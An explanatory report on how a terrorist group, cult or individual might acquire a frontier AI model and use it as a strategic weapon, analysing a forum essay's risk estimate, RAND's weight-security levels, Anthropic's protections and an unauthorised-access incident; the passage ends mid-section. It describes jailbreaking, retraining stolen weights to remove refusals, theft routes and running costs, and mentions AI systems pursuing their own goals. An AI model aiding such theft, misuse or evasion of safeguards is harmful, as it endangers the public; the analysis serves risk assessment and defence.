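# Non-state groups acquiring a powerful AI system and using it as a weapon before others can respond

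## The scenario and the conditions it needs

Writers on AI safety have long worried about a powerful AI system falling into the wrong hands. In one version of this worry, a non-state group, such as a terrorist organisation, a cult or a single determined person, obtains one of the most capable AI systems in existence and uses it as a weapon before governments or the leading developers can react. The resulting harm, or the power the group gains, is so great that better-intentioned people never get to build a safe system of comparable strength. A non-state group here means any organisation, cell or individual that acts without a government's authority and is willing to do mass harm.

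For that to happen, some group has to meet five conditions:

1. Intent: the group wants mass harm or domination.
2. Acquisition: it obtains a powerful enough AI system.
3. Control: it can make the system do what it wants.
4. Strategic effect: the result changes what states can do, where an ordinary weapon kills locally.
5. Timing: the effect comes before others respond.

The same group must meet all of the conditions. If a sect wants a catastrophe but has no model, and thieves have stolen a model but do not want to kill anyone, the conditions are not met unless the thieves sell the model to the sect.

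The story's ending needs a separate argument, because all five conditions could hold, and a country could suffer terribly, while developers elsewhere still built a safe alternative, meaning an AI system of comparable power whose makers have good grounds to believe it does what they intend. To prevent this, the group would have to control, ruin or frighten off everyone who might build one.

*Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, a short forum essay, breaks the core of the scenario into three conditions, and its author puts the chance of all three being met at roughly one in eight. Someone malicious must exist. Such a person must get the code for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a human can. And one of those who get it must succeed in turning it into a singleton, a single power that no rival can challenge. The last condition combines control,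 strategic effect and timing, which are worth separating because different facts bear on each. Whether a group can steer an AI system depends on the software and the group's skill, while whether anyone stops the group in time depends mostly on other people.

### Using a model and holding its weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so which models qualify changes as better ones appear. A model is defined by its weights, the numbers learned in training that turn an input into an output. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that over 100 independent experts helped guide. This is one reason the scenario has the group acquire a system rather than build one. Copying finished weights costs very little by comparison,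 and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's help.

Most people use a model without handling its weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests to the developer's computers through an interface known as an API. Bengio and colleagues order the ways of releasing a model by degree of access. A developer may keep a model entirely to itself, offer it only inside one application, sell API access, or also let customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. In all these arrangements the weights stay with the developer. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Some developers also publish the training data and code.

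A would-be attacker is much less constrained with a copy of a model than with an account on the developer's service. A developer that runs the model itself can monitor how people use it and fix a flaw for every user at once. It can also add safeguards, which make the model or the service around it refuse or block harmful requests. Some safeguards are trained into the model, and others are separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. Users do get past them with carefully worded requests, a practice known as jailbreaking, but they do so on the developer's own systems, and the developer can close the gap afterwards.

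None of this holds once the group has the weights. It can run the model without filters, retrain it until it stops refusing, and use it without any developer seeing the requests. The weights also can't be recalled. A hosting site can take down a file, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated actor can find a copy that somebody else has kept. Stealing weights gives a group much the same control as downloading them, but the stolen model may be more capable, since closed models are on average ahead of open-weight ones. The capability lag is how long it takes openly available models to catch up with the best ones. A group that cannot steal a model has to wait that long, which gives others time to prepare.

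A group that has acquired a model still has to achieve something with it. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the tools they had before, such as web search. A model that only explains information available in any library provides no uplift. Researchers measure uplift in uplift studies, where some people attempt a task with an AI model and others attempt it with, for example, only the internet. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar comparison for whole releases, called marginal risk, which is how much danger a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A weakness they note is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

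### How large an effect, and how fast

The scenario changes considerably depending on what "strategic" means. In the fourth condition, a strategic weapon is one whose use changes what states can do. Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, described a similar kind of weapon to the US Senate's Armed Services Committee. Mitre (2025) put "wonder weapons" first among five national security problems that AGI could create. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he worried about a first mover gaining an advantage through "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon".

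A decisive strategic advantage requires more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki notes that the advantage depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that would have let someone conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because a ruler may have to be safe from every present and future attack. A group that killed a large part of humanity and perished in the attempt would easily meet the fourth condition without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage. Arguments about the scenario often confuse the two, but evidence that terrorists could not rule the world is not necessarily evidence that they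 could not cause a catastrophe.

How fast AI itself improves affects the fifth condition. "Takeoff" usually means the rise from modest to vastly superhuman AI. *AI takeoff*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, puts a hard takeoff at minutes, days or months and a soft one, which other writers call slow, at years or decades. In Bostrom's classification, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a slow one lasts decades or centuries, and a moderate one falls in between. For a weapon, the exact duration matters less than what others can do in the meantime, so it is more useful to define a hard takeoff as one too fast for others to react to. A group with only a slight lead might then face no serious opponent a few days later. In a slow takeoff, governments and companies keep improving their own systems while the group works with the one it has.

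The forum essay assumes a hard takeoff. The five conditions do not require one, and the timing condition can be put without it. Let *W* be the response window, the time between the group's acquiring the system and an effective response by others. Let *p* be the time the group spends preparing, and *e* the time its attack takes to have its effect. The condition is then

*p* + *e* < *W*.

A theft that nobody notices makes *W* longer. If a defence is already in place when the group acquires the system, *W* is zero and first use is impossible. First use here means use before others have a defence or an equal system ready, even if someone has used such a system before.

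### What the scenario is not

Terrorists already use AI, but mostly in ways that have little to do with this scenario. *Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, 2024), a concept note from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, describes the uses that researchers have seen or expect, which are propaganda images, video and audio, help with learning and planning, and drones. It reports that at least 65 violent non-state actors could deploy drones by 2023. When it was written, nobody had confirmed whether terrorists were using language models to analyse data for their attacks. Such uses can make a group more dangerous without making it a strategic power. They also fit the usual purpose of terrorism, which Cook and colleagues define as violence or the threat of it, typically against civilians and for political, religious or other ends, that creates fear and carries a message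 beyond its immediate victims. A group can achieve that purpose with a bomb in a market, so the scenario needs a group with much larger aims.

Misuse by states is a different danger with a larger literature. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse*, the two misuse catastrophes that people have discussed most are unusually destructive wars and an expansionist, stable totalitarianism. Both suggest governments, which have armies and police forces. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI developer Anthropic, similarly separates misuse by small actors, where he fears mainly biological and cyber weapons, from misuse by large actors, where he fears AI-enabled tyranny. The strongest form of the scenario fits neither category neatly, because it gives a small actor the ambitions of a large one. State sponsorship also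 blurs the line between state and non-state misuse, since a group that a government arms and directs is hardly acting without a government's authority. Cook and colleagues devote a chapter to state-sponsored terrorism.

The third condition excludes cases in which an AI system acts against everyone's wishes. Bengio and colleagues call it a loss of control scenario when one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and they class it as a malfunction, separate from malicious use. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of Mitre's remarks, also separates the two, listing nonexperts who gain the means to develop weapons of mass destruction as one problem and "artificial entities with agency" as another, alongside wonder weapons, systemic shifts in power and instability. If a group sets a stolen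 system to work and the system then pursues a goal of its own, the result may be just as bad, but the group has caused an accident rather than used a weapon.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), the best-known early study of the wider subject, deliberately stopped short of this scenario. It drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford, and Amodei was one of its 26 authors. It defined malicious use as any practice meant to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and sorted the threats into digital security (such as automated hacking), physical security (such as drone attacks) and political security (such as surveillance and tailored propaganda). Brundage and colleagues argued that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, putting them within reach of more people, and would also make new kinds of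 attack possible.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", published in February 2018, covered only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. That did not include an AI system that a small group could use as a strategic weapon. The five-year period ended in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

Two of Brundage and colleagues' judgements do carry over to this scenario. They doubted that limits on the spread of AI code could ever suffice, since well-resourced and motivated actors can turn to espionage. They also thought the most massive harms the least likely, reasoning that governments and large corporations have the most to lose and so would adopt good defences first, although the risk would depend on how quickly attack and defence developed relative to each other. They looked further ahead only in their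 conclusion, to powerful systems with a "just add your own goals" property, which is close to the second and third conditions combined. Such systems might do unprecedented kinds of damage, depending on whose orders they followed.

### Where evidence on each condition can come from

No group has done what the scenario describes, so the evidence comes from cases that each resemble part of it. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, provides evidence of intent. Its history is also evidence on strategic effect, because it shows the gap between knowing about a weapon and killing large numbers of people with it. A laboratory trial of uplift tests whether AI narrows that gap.

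On acquisition, RAND's security levels rate how well a developer could protect its weights against increasingly skilled thieves, and the capability lag of open-weight models indicates how long a group without such skill would have to wait. Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, has used AI in ways that provide a modest but real test of the control condition. The timing condition can be tested against cyber attacks by AI in 2026, including how long defenders took to notice them, and against a 2015 dispute over whether many people with equally good AI could stop one attacker. The claim about a safe alternative is relevant only to someone who accepts all five conditions. Supporting a policy proposal requires less agreement than that. The proposals differ mainly in which condition they address: some are meant to keep powerful models away from such groups, and others to have a response ready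 on the assumption that the models will spread.

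## An argument that put the chance at one in eight

*Malicious non-state actors and AI safety* gives a short argument for the figure of one in eight. Assuming a hard takeoff, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of three claims: a malicious actor exists, one gets the code, and one of those uses it to establish a singleton. The author chose 0.5 because each claim seemed about as likely to be true as false. Multiplying them gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The author called these numbers guesses and asked readers whether the result was reasonable.

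The author defended the second claim by arguing that secrets are hard to keep. Much AI research is public. If the important parts were private, a malicious person could steal them, or join the organisation and behave decently for as long as necessary. The author thought developers prepare for ordinary cyber criminals, who rarely risk a break-in or threaten staff, but that someone hoping to take over the world might do both. For the third claim, the author supposed an attacker could find enough cheap computing power to outdo the legitimate developers for a while, and gain more time by skipping safety tests.

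Both arguments have weaknesses. Code is worth much less than weights, since whoever has only the code must still pay for a training run. Safety tests partly check whether a system does what its operator wants, so an attacker who skips them gains speed but may lose control of the system. The third claim requires both speed and control.

### What the figure depends on

Multiplying is legitimate only if the later factors are conditional probabilities. Let *A* be the existence of a malicious actor, *B* one of them getting the code, and *C* one of those using it to take control. *P*(*B* | *A*) means the probability of *B* given that *A* is true. The rule is then

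*P*(*A* and *B* and *C*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* | *A*) × *P*(*C* | *A* and *B*).

The essay's wording fits the rule, because each claim is about people who already satisfy the previous one. If the three 0.5s were unconditional probabilities, multiplying them would not necessarily give the chance of all three events happening together, which could be anything from 0 to 0.5 depending on how the events are related.

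The one-in-eight chance also applies only if there is a hard takeoff. If a hard takeoff has a 20% chance, this route to disaster adds 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk. A full estimate would need a separate figure for slower takeoffs, in which the attacker has more competition.

A bigger problem is that the 0.5s reflect a lack of evidence. The author found each claim "quite plausibly correct, and quite plausibly incorrect". If someone assigns 0.5 to every claim they lack evidence about, the result depends on how many claims they list. The five conditions in the previous section, at 0.5 each, would give 1/32, or about 3%, while the single question "Will a malicious actor take over the world?" would give 50%.

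The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. At 0.2 for each factor the product is 0.008, and at 0.1 it is 0.001, which is 125 times lower than the essay's figure. Someone with very little idea of the factors might well spread their belief evenly across orders of magnitude, so that each factor is as likely to lie between 1% and 10% as between 10% and 100%. The average value of a factor is then about 0.21. If the three uncertainties are independent, the product averages about 1% and has a median of 0.1%. Such ignorance doesn't justify dismissing the danger, but it doesn't support an estimate of one in eight.

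### Whether anyone wants such harm

The author could not see what would justify much lower factors. Some replies offered evidence against the first factor, the existence of a suitable villain. One commenter cited two essays by the writer Gwern. According to *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, most terrorists are impulsive and prepare poorly, and the most common number of casualties in an attack is close to zero, even though much more destructive attacks would be easy to carry out. Gwern infers that terrorists are either stupid or not mainly interested in killing.

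*Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, an essay by Gwern, argues that terrorists aren't mainly interested in politics. It cites the political scientist Max Abrahms, who listed seven habits of terrorist groups that a rational political strategist would be unlikely to have. For example, groups change their political platforms, reject offers of serious concessions, attack rivals with an identical platform more often than the common enemy, and carry on after their grievance has gone. Gwern also quotes a count of 648 groups known between 1968 and 2006, of which only 4% obtained their strategic demands. Gwern thinks people join for friendship, identity and status, often following friends or relatives, and that the group becomes a kind of family. The financial records of al-Qaeda in Iraq are consistent with this. Researchers at RAND found that most of the group's spending was on members' pay, including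 payments to the families of dead and imprisoned members. They also found that a local branch carried out one more attack for every extra $2,700 it received, although the materials for an attack cost far less.

The 4% success rate is weak evidence that few people want to cause maximum harm, since a group can fail politically and still want to kill as many people as possible. The casualty figures are better evidence, because if many people wanted maximum harm, we would expect some to have chosen the deadlier options already open to them, and hardly any have. The commenter concluded that deliberately hostile AI was not worth worrying about.

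The essay's author replied that most terrorists want some political change, and with an AGI they could bring it about and then stop. The author instead feared people who value hurting others for its own sake, such as mass shooters and serial killers. Another commenter objected that almost no such killers have an abstract wish to cause as much harm as possible, and cited a US Department of Justice study that traced mass shootings to a violent and traumatic background, a short period of crisis and ready access to guns. The author conceded the point. It seems to weaken the essay more than the author allowed, because someone in a short crisis is unlikely to carry out a plan that, by the author's own account, might involve decades of training.

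An article in Scientific American makes a more general case against what the psychologist Roy Baumeister calls "the myth of pure evil", the belief that people commit violence for no rational reason. Psychologists have found that people use violence for gain, revenge, status or ideology. The political scientist John Mueller studied 52 cases of Islamist extremists who targeted the United States and found that their motives were often instrumental or vengeful. Most such motives put some limit on the destruction, if only because a conqueror needs subjects and a person seeking status needs an audience. Ideology may set no limit, because a believer may think that the world has to end so that a better one can begin. Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a group with such a motive. Such a believer may take no pleasure in suffering and would not be malicious in the essay's sense, but would still meet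 the intent condition. Counting only sadists therefore underestimates how many people meet it.

### How many people could try

After conceding the point about mass shooters, the author still argued that one person willing to destroy the world might be enough, and that there are eight billion people. The author also thought that history provides almost no data on how many people would destroy the world if they could, since hardly anyone has ever had the opportunity.

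This makes it hard to deny that someone wants the worst outcome, but it is much weaker evidence that such a person can get near a powerful AI system. If one person in ten million would destroy the world given the chance, there would be 800 of them on Earth, but the expected number in a random group of 300 people with some access to such a system would be 0.00003.

A commenter who took the danger fairly seriously made roughly this distinction. The commenter guessed, from an estimate of how common psychopathy is, that perhaps 1% of people would act malevolently if they had an AGI, but that the great majority of them have almost no chance of obtaining one. That left "maybe a few hundred (??)" people in the world to consider. The commenter's guesses for individuals ranged from 1% for a very rich and corrupt businessman to as much as 50% for a member of the core development team.

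A few hundred people can still add up to a large risk. If each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With 300 people and *p* = 0.001, this is about 26%, but nobody knows *p*. The author thought that a typical, highly motivated malicious person had much more than a 1% chance unless developers took security very seriously. The commenter worked out a personal plan for getting hold of an AGI through a chain of acquaintances, multiplied the probabilities of the steps, and got odds of 20 million to one against. The commenter thought that "going all in" might shorten the odds to 10,000 to one.

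| Chance for each person | Where it comes from | Chance that at least one of 300 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | a chance the author thought too low | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | an illustration | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | the commenter's odds with total commitment | 3% |
| 1 in 20 million | the commenter's first plan | 0.0015% |

The table's figures apply only if all 300 people are malevolent and make an attempt. If the few hundred are instead the people with access, and 1% of them are malevolent, that leaves three people, and a 1 in 1,000 chance for each gives a risk of 0.3%. These are also mostly chances of obtaining the system, and using it to take over the world would be a further step.

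The formula treats each attempt as independent, which is doubtful because attackers would face the same defences and may belong to the same organisation, and a failed attempt may lead the developer to tighten its security. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that security is poor, which would give each attacker a 1% chance of success, and that otherwise nobody can succeed. Each person's chance still averages 0.001, but the probability that at least one succeeds is now a tenth of 95%, or about 9.5%. Only one person can establish a singleton, however, and if successes exclude each other, the probability rises to 300 × 0.001, or 30%. That is the highest it can be under any pattern of dependence if the average stays at 0.001. If all 300 succeed or fail together, it is 0.1%.

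Intent and access may be related as well. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, note that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. Reaching the top of a state takes patience and organisation, so harmful people are not all impulsive loners. If malevolent people tend to seek power, the people close to a powerful AI system are more likely than average to be malevolent, and the figure of 0.00003 above is too low. But these dictators did their damage through armies and police forces, so the evidence doesn't show that a small group could do the same.

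Althaus and Baumann worry that technology could make up for some of that difference. They warn that malevolent people with transformative AI or whole brain emulation (running a copy of a person's brain on a computer) could cause existential risks and suffering on a vast scale. *Risks from malevolent actors* summarises their proposals, which include keeping malevolent traits out of AI training environments and choosing people who score low on measures of malevolence for any brain emulation. Neither of these would stop an outsider with a stolen model. The forum essay suggests thorough security clearance for staff and better physical security, which address non-state groups more directly. The case for these measures doesn't depend on the one-in-eight estimate being right.

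### Estimates from a panel and from insurers

A handful of people replied to the forum essay, and at least one of them said they had no particular expertise. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed a much larger group for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. For each risk within their own expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the period to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy.

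Two of the study's 24 risks are close to this report's subject. "Weapons & cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack others. The experts put the probability of catastrophe from it at 21.0% on average if governments and organisations take no further precautions. "Dangerous capabilities" covers misuse, but also accidents and AI systems with goals of their own, and its average was 21.5%. Both figures fell to 12% when the experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

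It is a coincidence that 12% is close to one in eight. The essay's figure is the chance of a world takeover if there is a hard takeoff, with no time limit. In the Delphi study, a cyber attack that cost $101 billion would count as a catastrophe, even though it would leave the world's governments and AI developers in place. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that the weapons category ranges from national autonomous weapons programmes to lone actors with off-the-shelf tools, so the share of the 21% that belongs to non-state groups cannot be determined.

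Even for the harms it describes, the panel may have been too pessimistic. Its members were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and they had no established record as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which domain experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record did. Forecasting tournaments put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, although they used a far stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths. The format may also have raised the panel's numbers. Even with precautions, all 24 risks kept a probability of at least 5%, and a person with 100 points to divide is unlikely to give anything a hundredth of a point. The reported 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks, from 15.1% to 27.5%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average and doesn't account for errors the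 whole panel may share.

A survey can also cover only harms that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from this difficulty and divides catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on past events tend to assume that nothing worse can happen than the worst thing that already has, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. People have imagined a non-state group using AI as a strategic weapon but have not yet seen it happen, so an estimate from past cases alone would put the risk at zero.

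Carpenter and colleagues propose a regular procedure for estimating the risk of such events. One team writes a detailed account of a possible catastrophe, including the actors, their choices and the points where someone could have prevented it. Insurance underwriters, working separately, then estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. An agency combines their estimates with figures for observed events, publishes the result and commissions another account. The proposal is modelled on an American terrorism insurance programme that already asks insurers to estimate their losses from specific attacks that have never happened.

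The mathematics is simple at its core. If an event happens on average *λ* times a year and costs *ξ* each time, the expected annual loss is *λξ*. Suppose that an analyst who does no systematic speculation notices an imagined risk with probability *π*. That analyst's average error is then

(*π* − 1)*λξ*,

which is negative whenever *π* is below 1. For instance, an event with a 1% annual rate and a cost of $1 trillion has an expected loss of $10 billion a year. An analyst with a one-in-five chance of noticing it will on average underestimate the loss by $8 billion.

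This result depends on the underwriters being right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses, but in their basic model those errors average out to zero, and they admit that without an actual catastrophe there is nothing to check the estimates against. Vivid stories could easily frighten everyone into overestimating the losses. Carpenter and colleagues consider this case, which they call hyperanxiety, because an inflated estimate could lead a regulator to delay or ban a useful technology. One protection is to keep the people who write the stories separate from the underwriters, but in the forum essay the same person wrote the story and set the odds.

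The detail also helps, because it gives an underwriter something to check. To check the essay's second claim, for example, an underwriter can ask security specialists how hard it is to steal a frontier model. They can say much more about that than anyone can about how many people would like to end the world.

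## Stealing a frontier model: RAND's security levels

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) put roughly that question to 32 specialists, including government security staff, employees of the leading developers, and two experts on insider threats. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note in *AI Integrity*, a paper on secret tampering with AI systems, that RAND supplied a threat model and a defence framework, and that developers have yet to implement the framework fully.

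RAND sorts attacks by the resources behind them into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. These range from attacks by an amateur with a few days to spare to attacks by the most capable states. RAND also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the class of attack it should stop. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop an OC3 operation or anything weaker.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Who typically attacks at this level | Level that should stop it |
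|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | one capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | $1 million | criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
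| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, one year | $10 million | leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | the most capable states, for a handful of top priorities | SL5 |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so a skilled hacker group making a half-hearted attempt counts as OC2. Each security level includes the requirements of the levels below it. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It thought SL5 was impossible in 2024 and that a developer would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

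RAND's experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some believed the SL3 measures would keep everybody out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. They agreed much more about the first three classes of attacker, which matter most for a non-state group acting alone.

### Where terrorist groups fall on the scale

RAND's third class includes only "well-resourced" terrorist organisations, and few groups would qualify. A group that recruits mainly through friends and relatives will struggle to find ten experienced security professionals and keep them at work for months. Money is also a serious obstacle. Researchers found one extra attack by al-Qaeda in Iraq for every $2,700, and at that rate $1 million corresponds to about 370 attacks. A group with ordinary terrorist aims would do better to spend the money on attacks than on a theft that may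 fail, though a group that wants a catastrophe might still choose the theft.

Banerjee and Aarne rate terrorists' abilities lower, describing terrorist organisations as having limited budgets and minimal to moderate technical skills, which restrict them to simple attacks. They think such a group is moderately likely to try to tamper with an AI system, but less likely than a state to succeed. Their assessment doesn't cover theft of weights, which is probably harder than tampering because some kinds of tampering require no access to the developer's systems. On their description, most terrorist groups belong in OC1 or OC2.

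RAND's method also makes its third class, OC3, look more dangerous than a typical terrorist group. RAND's experts scored an attack's feasibility for each class by considering the member best able to carry it out. A high score for OC3 may therefore reflect the abilities of a criminal syndicate or a senior researcher.

SL3 should therefore keep out nearly every non-state group that acts alone. This isn't certain, because RAND's scores apply to one operation at a time, and many attempts with small chances of success can add up to a large risk. The scores also date from 2024, and Banerjee and Aarne expect AI tools to let moderately skilled attackers do what used to take a state's resources. RAND measures group size in people, so if two people with many AI agents can do the work of ten professionals, a group may be more dangerous than its size suggests.

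### How well Anthropic guards its weights

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections it calls ASL-3, after the third AI Safety Level in its own policy, which uses a different scale from RAND's. In its report on the change, Anthropic describes the security measures as protecting model weights against non-state actors. They include a rule that two people must authorise certain actions, and limits on how much data can leave the company's systems. The data limits help because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, by RAND's estimate, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or prevent.

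The company's policy listed terrorist organisations and organised cybercrime groups among the attackers that this standard should stop. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing. The intended coverage is thus close to that of RAND's SL3, except that it omits the non-state groups that would worry a defender most.

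In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it hopes and expects to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but that it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It plans to substantially harden its internal systems by July 2027. It thinks its AI could plausibly automate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its safety goals by then, but the hardening is due some months later. Outsiders can check little of this because the public roadmap omits details that might help an attacker.

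Protection against the strongest states is further off. RAND's SL5 would keep weights on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it had built a prototype of how its main work would run under extreme security, although it had put less effort into physical security. It planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon.

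An incident in April 2026 showed that people can gain access to a restricted model without stealing it. Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considers capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. The group gained access on the day Anthropic announced a limited test release, and Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Fortune (2026), also relying on Bloomberg, reported that one member was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems.

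The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. The reports concern use of the model rather than theft of its weights, so Anthropic could still cut the group off. But the group still had access when Bloomberg's report appeared, which suggests that a developer may not notice misuse quickly. The case also shows that a model's security depends on every company that handles it. From SL3 upwards, RAND asks that suppliers' security be commensurate with the developer's own.

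### What a thief still lacks

RAND considered a stolen model easy to abuse. Besides the weights, a thief needs computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture (how its parts fit together). RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights because it is much less information and many more employees need to know it.

The computing power is affordable for modest use. A leading AI chip of 2024, Nvidia's H100, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model of two terabytes would fill 25 of them. That suggests a few dozen chips to run one copy of a model that size, whereas training GPT-4 took thousands of chip-years by RAND's estimate. RAND put the cost of running a model at under $0.005 per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A thousand words would then cost less than a cent. (RAND's text gives nearly the same amount as the price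 of a single word, which must be a slip, since it counts about four tokens to every three words.)

Running a model on a scale that might worry a government costs much more. If a group ran 1,000 copies day and night, each producing 50 tokens a second, they would produce 4.3 billion tokens a day, which at RAND's price costs about $21,600. A budget of $1 million, the most RAND allows an OC3 operation, would last 46 days if the group had spent nothing on the theft. These are 2024 prices for a service with many customers, and a thief with a few rented machines would probably pay more per token. The calculation also leaves out the cost of processing the text the copies read. Still, cost would limit the scale at which a small group could use the model, but wouldn't stop the group from using it.

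A few dozen chips are easy to hide, but thousands are harder to hide because they need a lot of electricity and must come from a seller or cloud company that may ask questions. A thief also needs staff who can keep a large model running without the developer's help. A thief who has only the weights would also have to recreate the methods and software that make the model faster or let it carry out long tasks.

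The thief also does not get the developer's next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, cites evidence that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. The computing power that developers use to train their best models has meanwhile grown about fivefold a year. Multiplied together, these rates give a fifteenfold annual increase in "effective compute", so a group that takes a year to prepare its attack would face defenders whose newest models were trained with about 15 times the effective compute of the stolen one. This does not establish how much better those models would be at defence. But a longer preparation time, *p* in the timing condition *p* + *e* < *W*, uses up more of the time available and also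 widens the gap in effective compute between the stolen model and the defenders' newest ones.

### Stealing know-how

In a study with twenty experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the 2024 levels to the techniques that developers use to build and improve their models. They define five insight security levels against the same five classes of attacker, and each level adds measures to those that protect the weights. Techniques are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents and employees' heads, and an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation. The main remedy is to divide the information so that few people know all of it.

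Most non-state groups lack the chips, data and engineers to apply a stolen training technique or stolen code, so either is worth much less to them than a stolen model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without these resources might sell the technique to someone better equipped.

Some techniques take few resources to apply, however. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out methods for improving a model after its main training, or for getting better results when it runs. A small team or even one person might use these methods to make a publicly available model considerably more capable. A group could then benefit from a developer's secrets without taking its weights, and security focused on the weights, which are one very large file, would not prevent this.

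### Insiders, sponsors and sellers

RAND puts insiders in the third class, even though an insider doesn't need ten colleagues or a million dollars, because stopping one requires about as much investment as stopping a criminal syndicate. SL2 is not designed to stop them. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger, but disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some wanted to reduce the number to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. If developers gave access at random, going from 300 people to 30 would make it roughly ten times less likely that one of them shared a sect's aims. It would be less effective against a determined sympathiser who had joined in order to get access.

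But the insider doesn't have to share the group's aims. An employee who leaks a model out of anger or on principle gives it to everyone, including people the employee would never knowingly help. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, of one of the most capable models of its time leaking irreversibly. It cited a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

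A state could also steal a model and pass it on, in which case the group's own place on RAND's scale would hardly matter. The developer would need SL4 or SL5 to prevent the theft. A government would have good reason to hesitate before handing over the weights, because it could not take them back, the group might turn on it, and investigators might trace the model to it. A sponsor would do better to let the group use the model on the state's own computers, where officials could monitor the group as a developer monitors its customers. The group would then have a powerful tool but would be supervised by a state with its own interests, and the case would look more like misuse by a state.

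Criminals have fewer such scruples and a motive to steal. Banerjee and Aarne think criminals would make much less money by tampering with a model than by stealing its weights. The richest buyers would presumably be states and rival companies, but weights are so easy to copy that a thief can sell them to a terrorist group as well. The thief might refuse because such a sale would attract the attention of intelligence agencies, and because every extra buyer could leak the model and destroy its price. Instead of buying, the group could wait for developers to release a comparable open-weight model.

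## Downloading a model: how far open-weight systems trail

A group that waits for an open-weight model doesn't need thieves, insiders or a sponsor. Most measurements from 2026 put the wait, or capability lag, at four to eight months. The range is wide because researchers test different skills and use different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

### Measuring the lag

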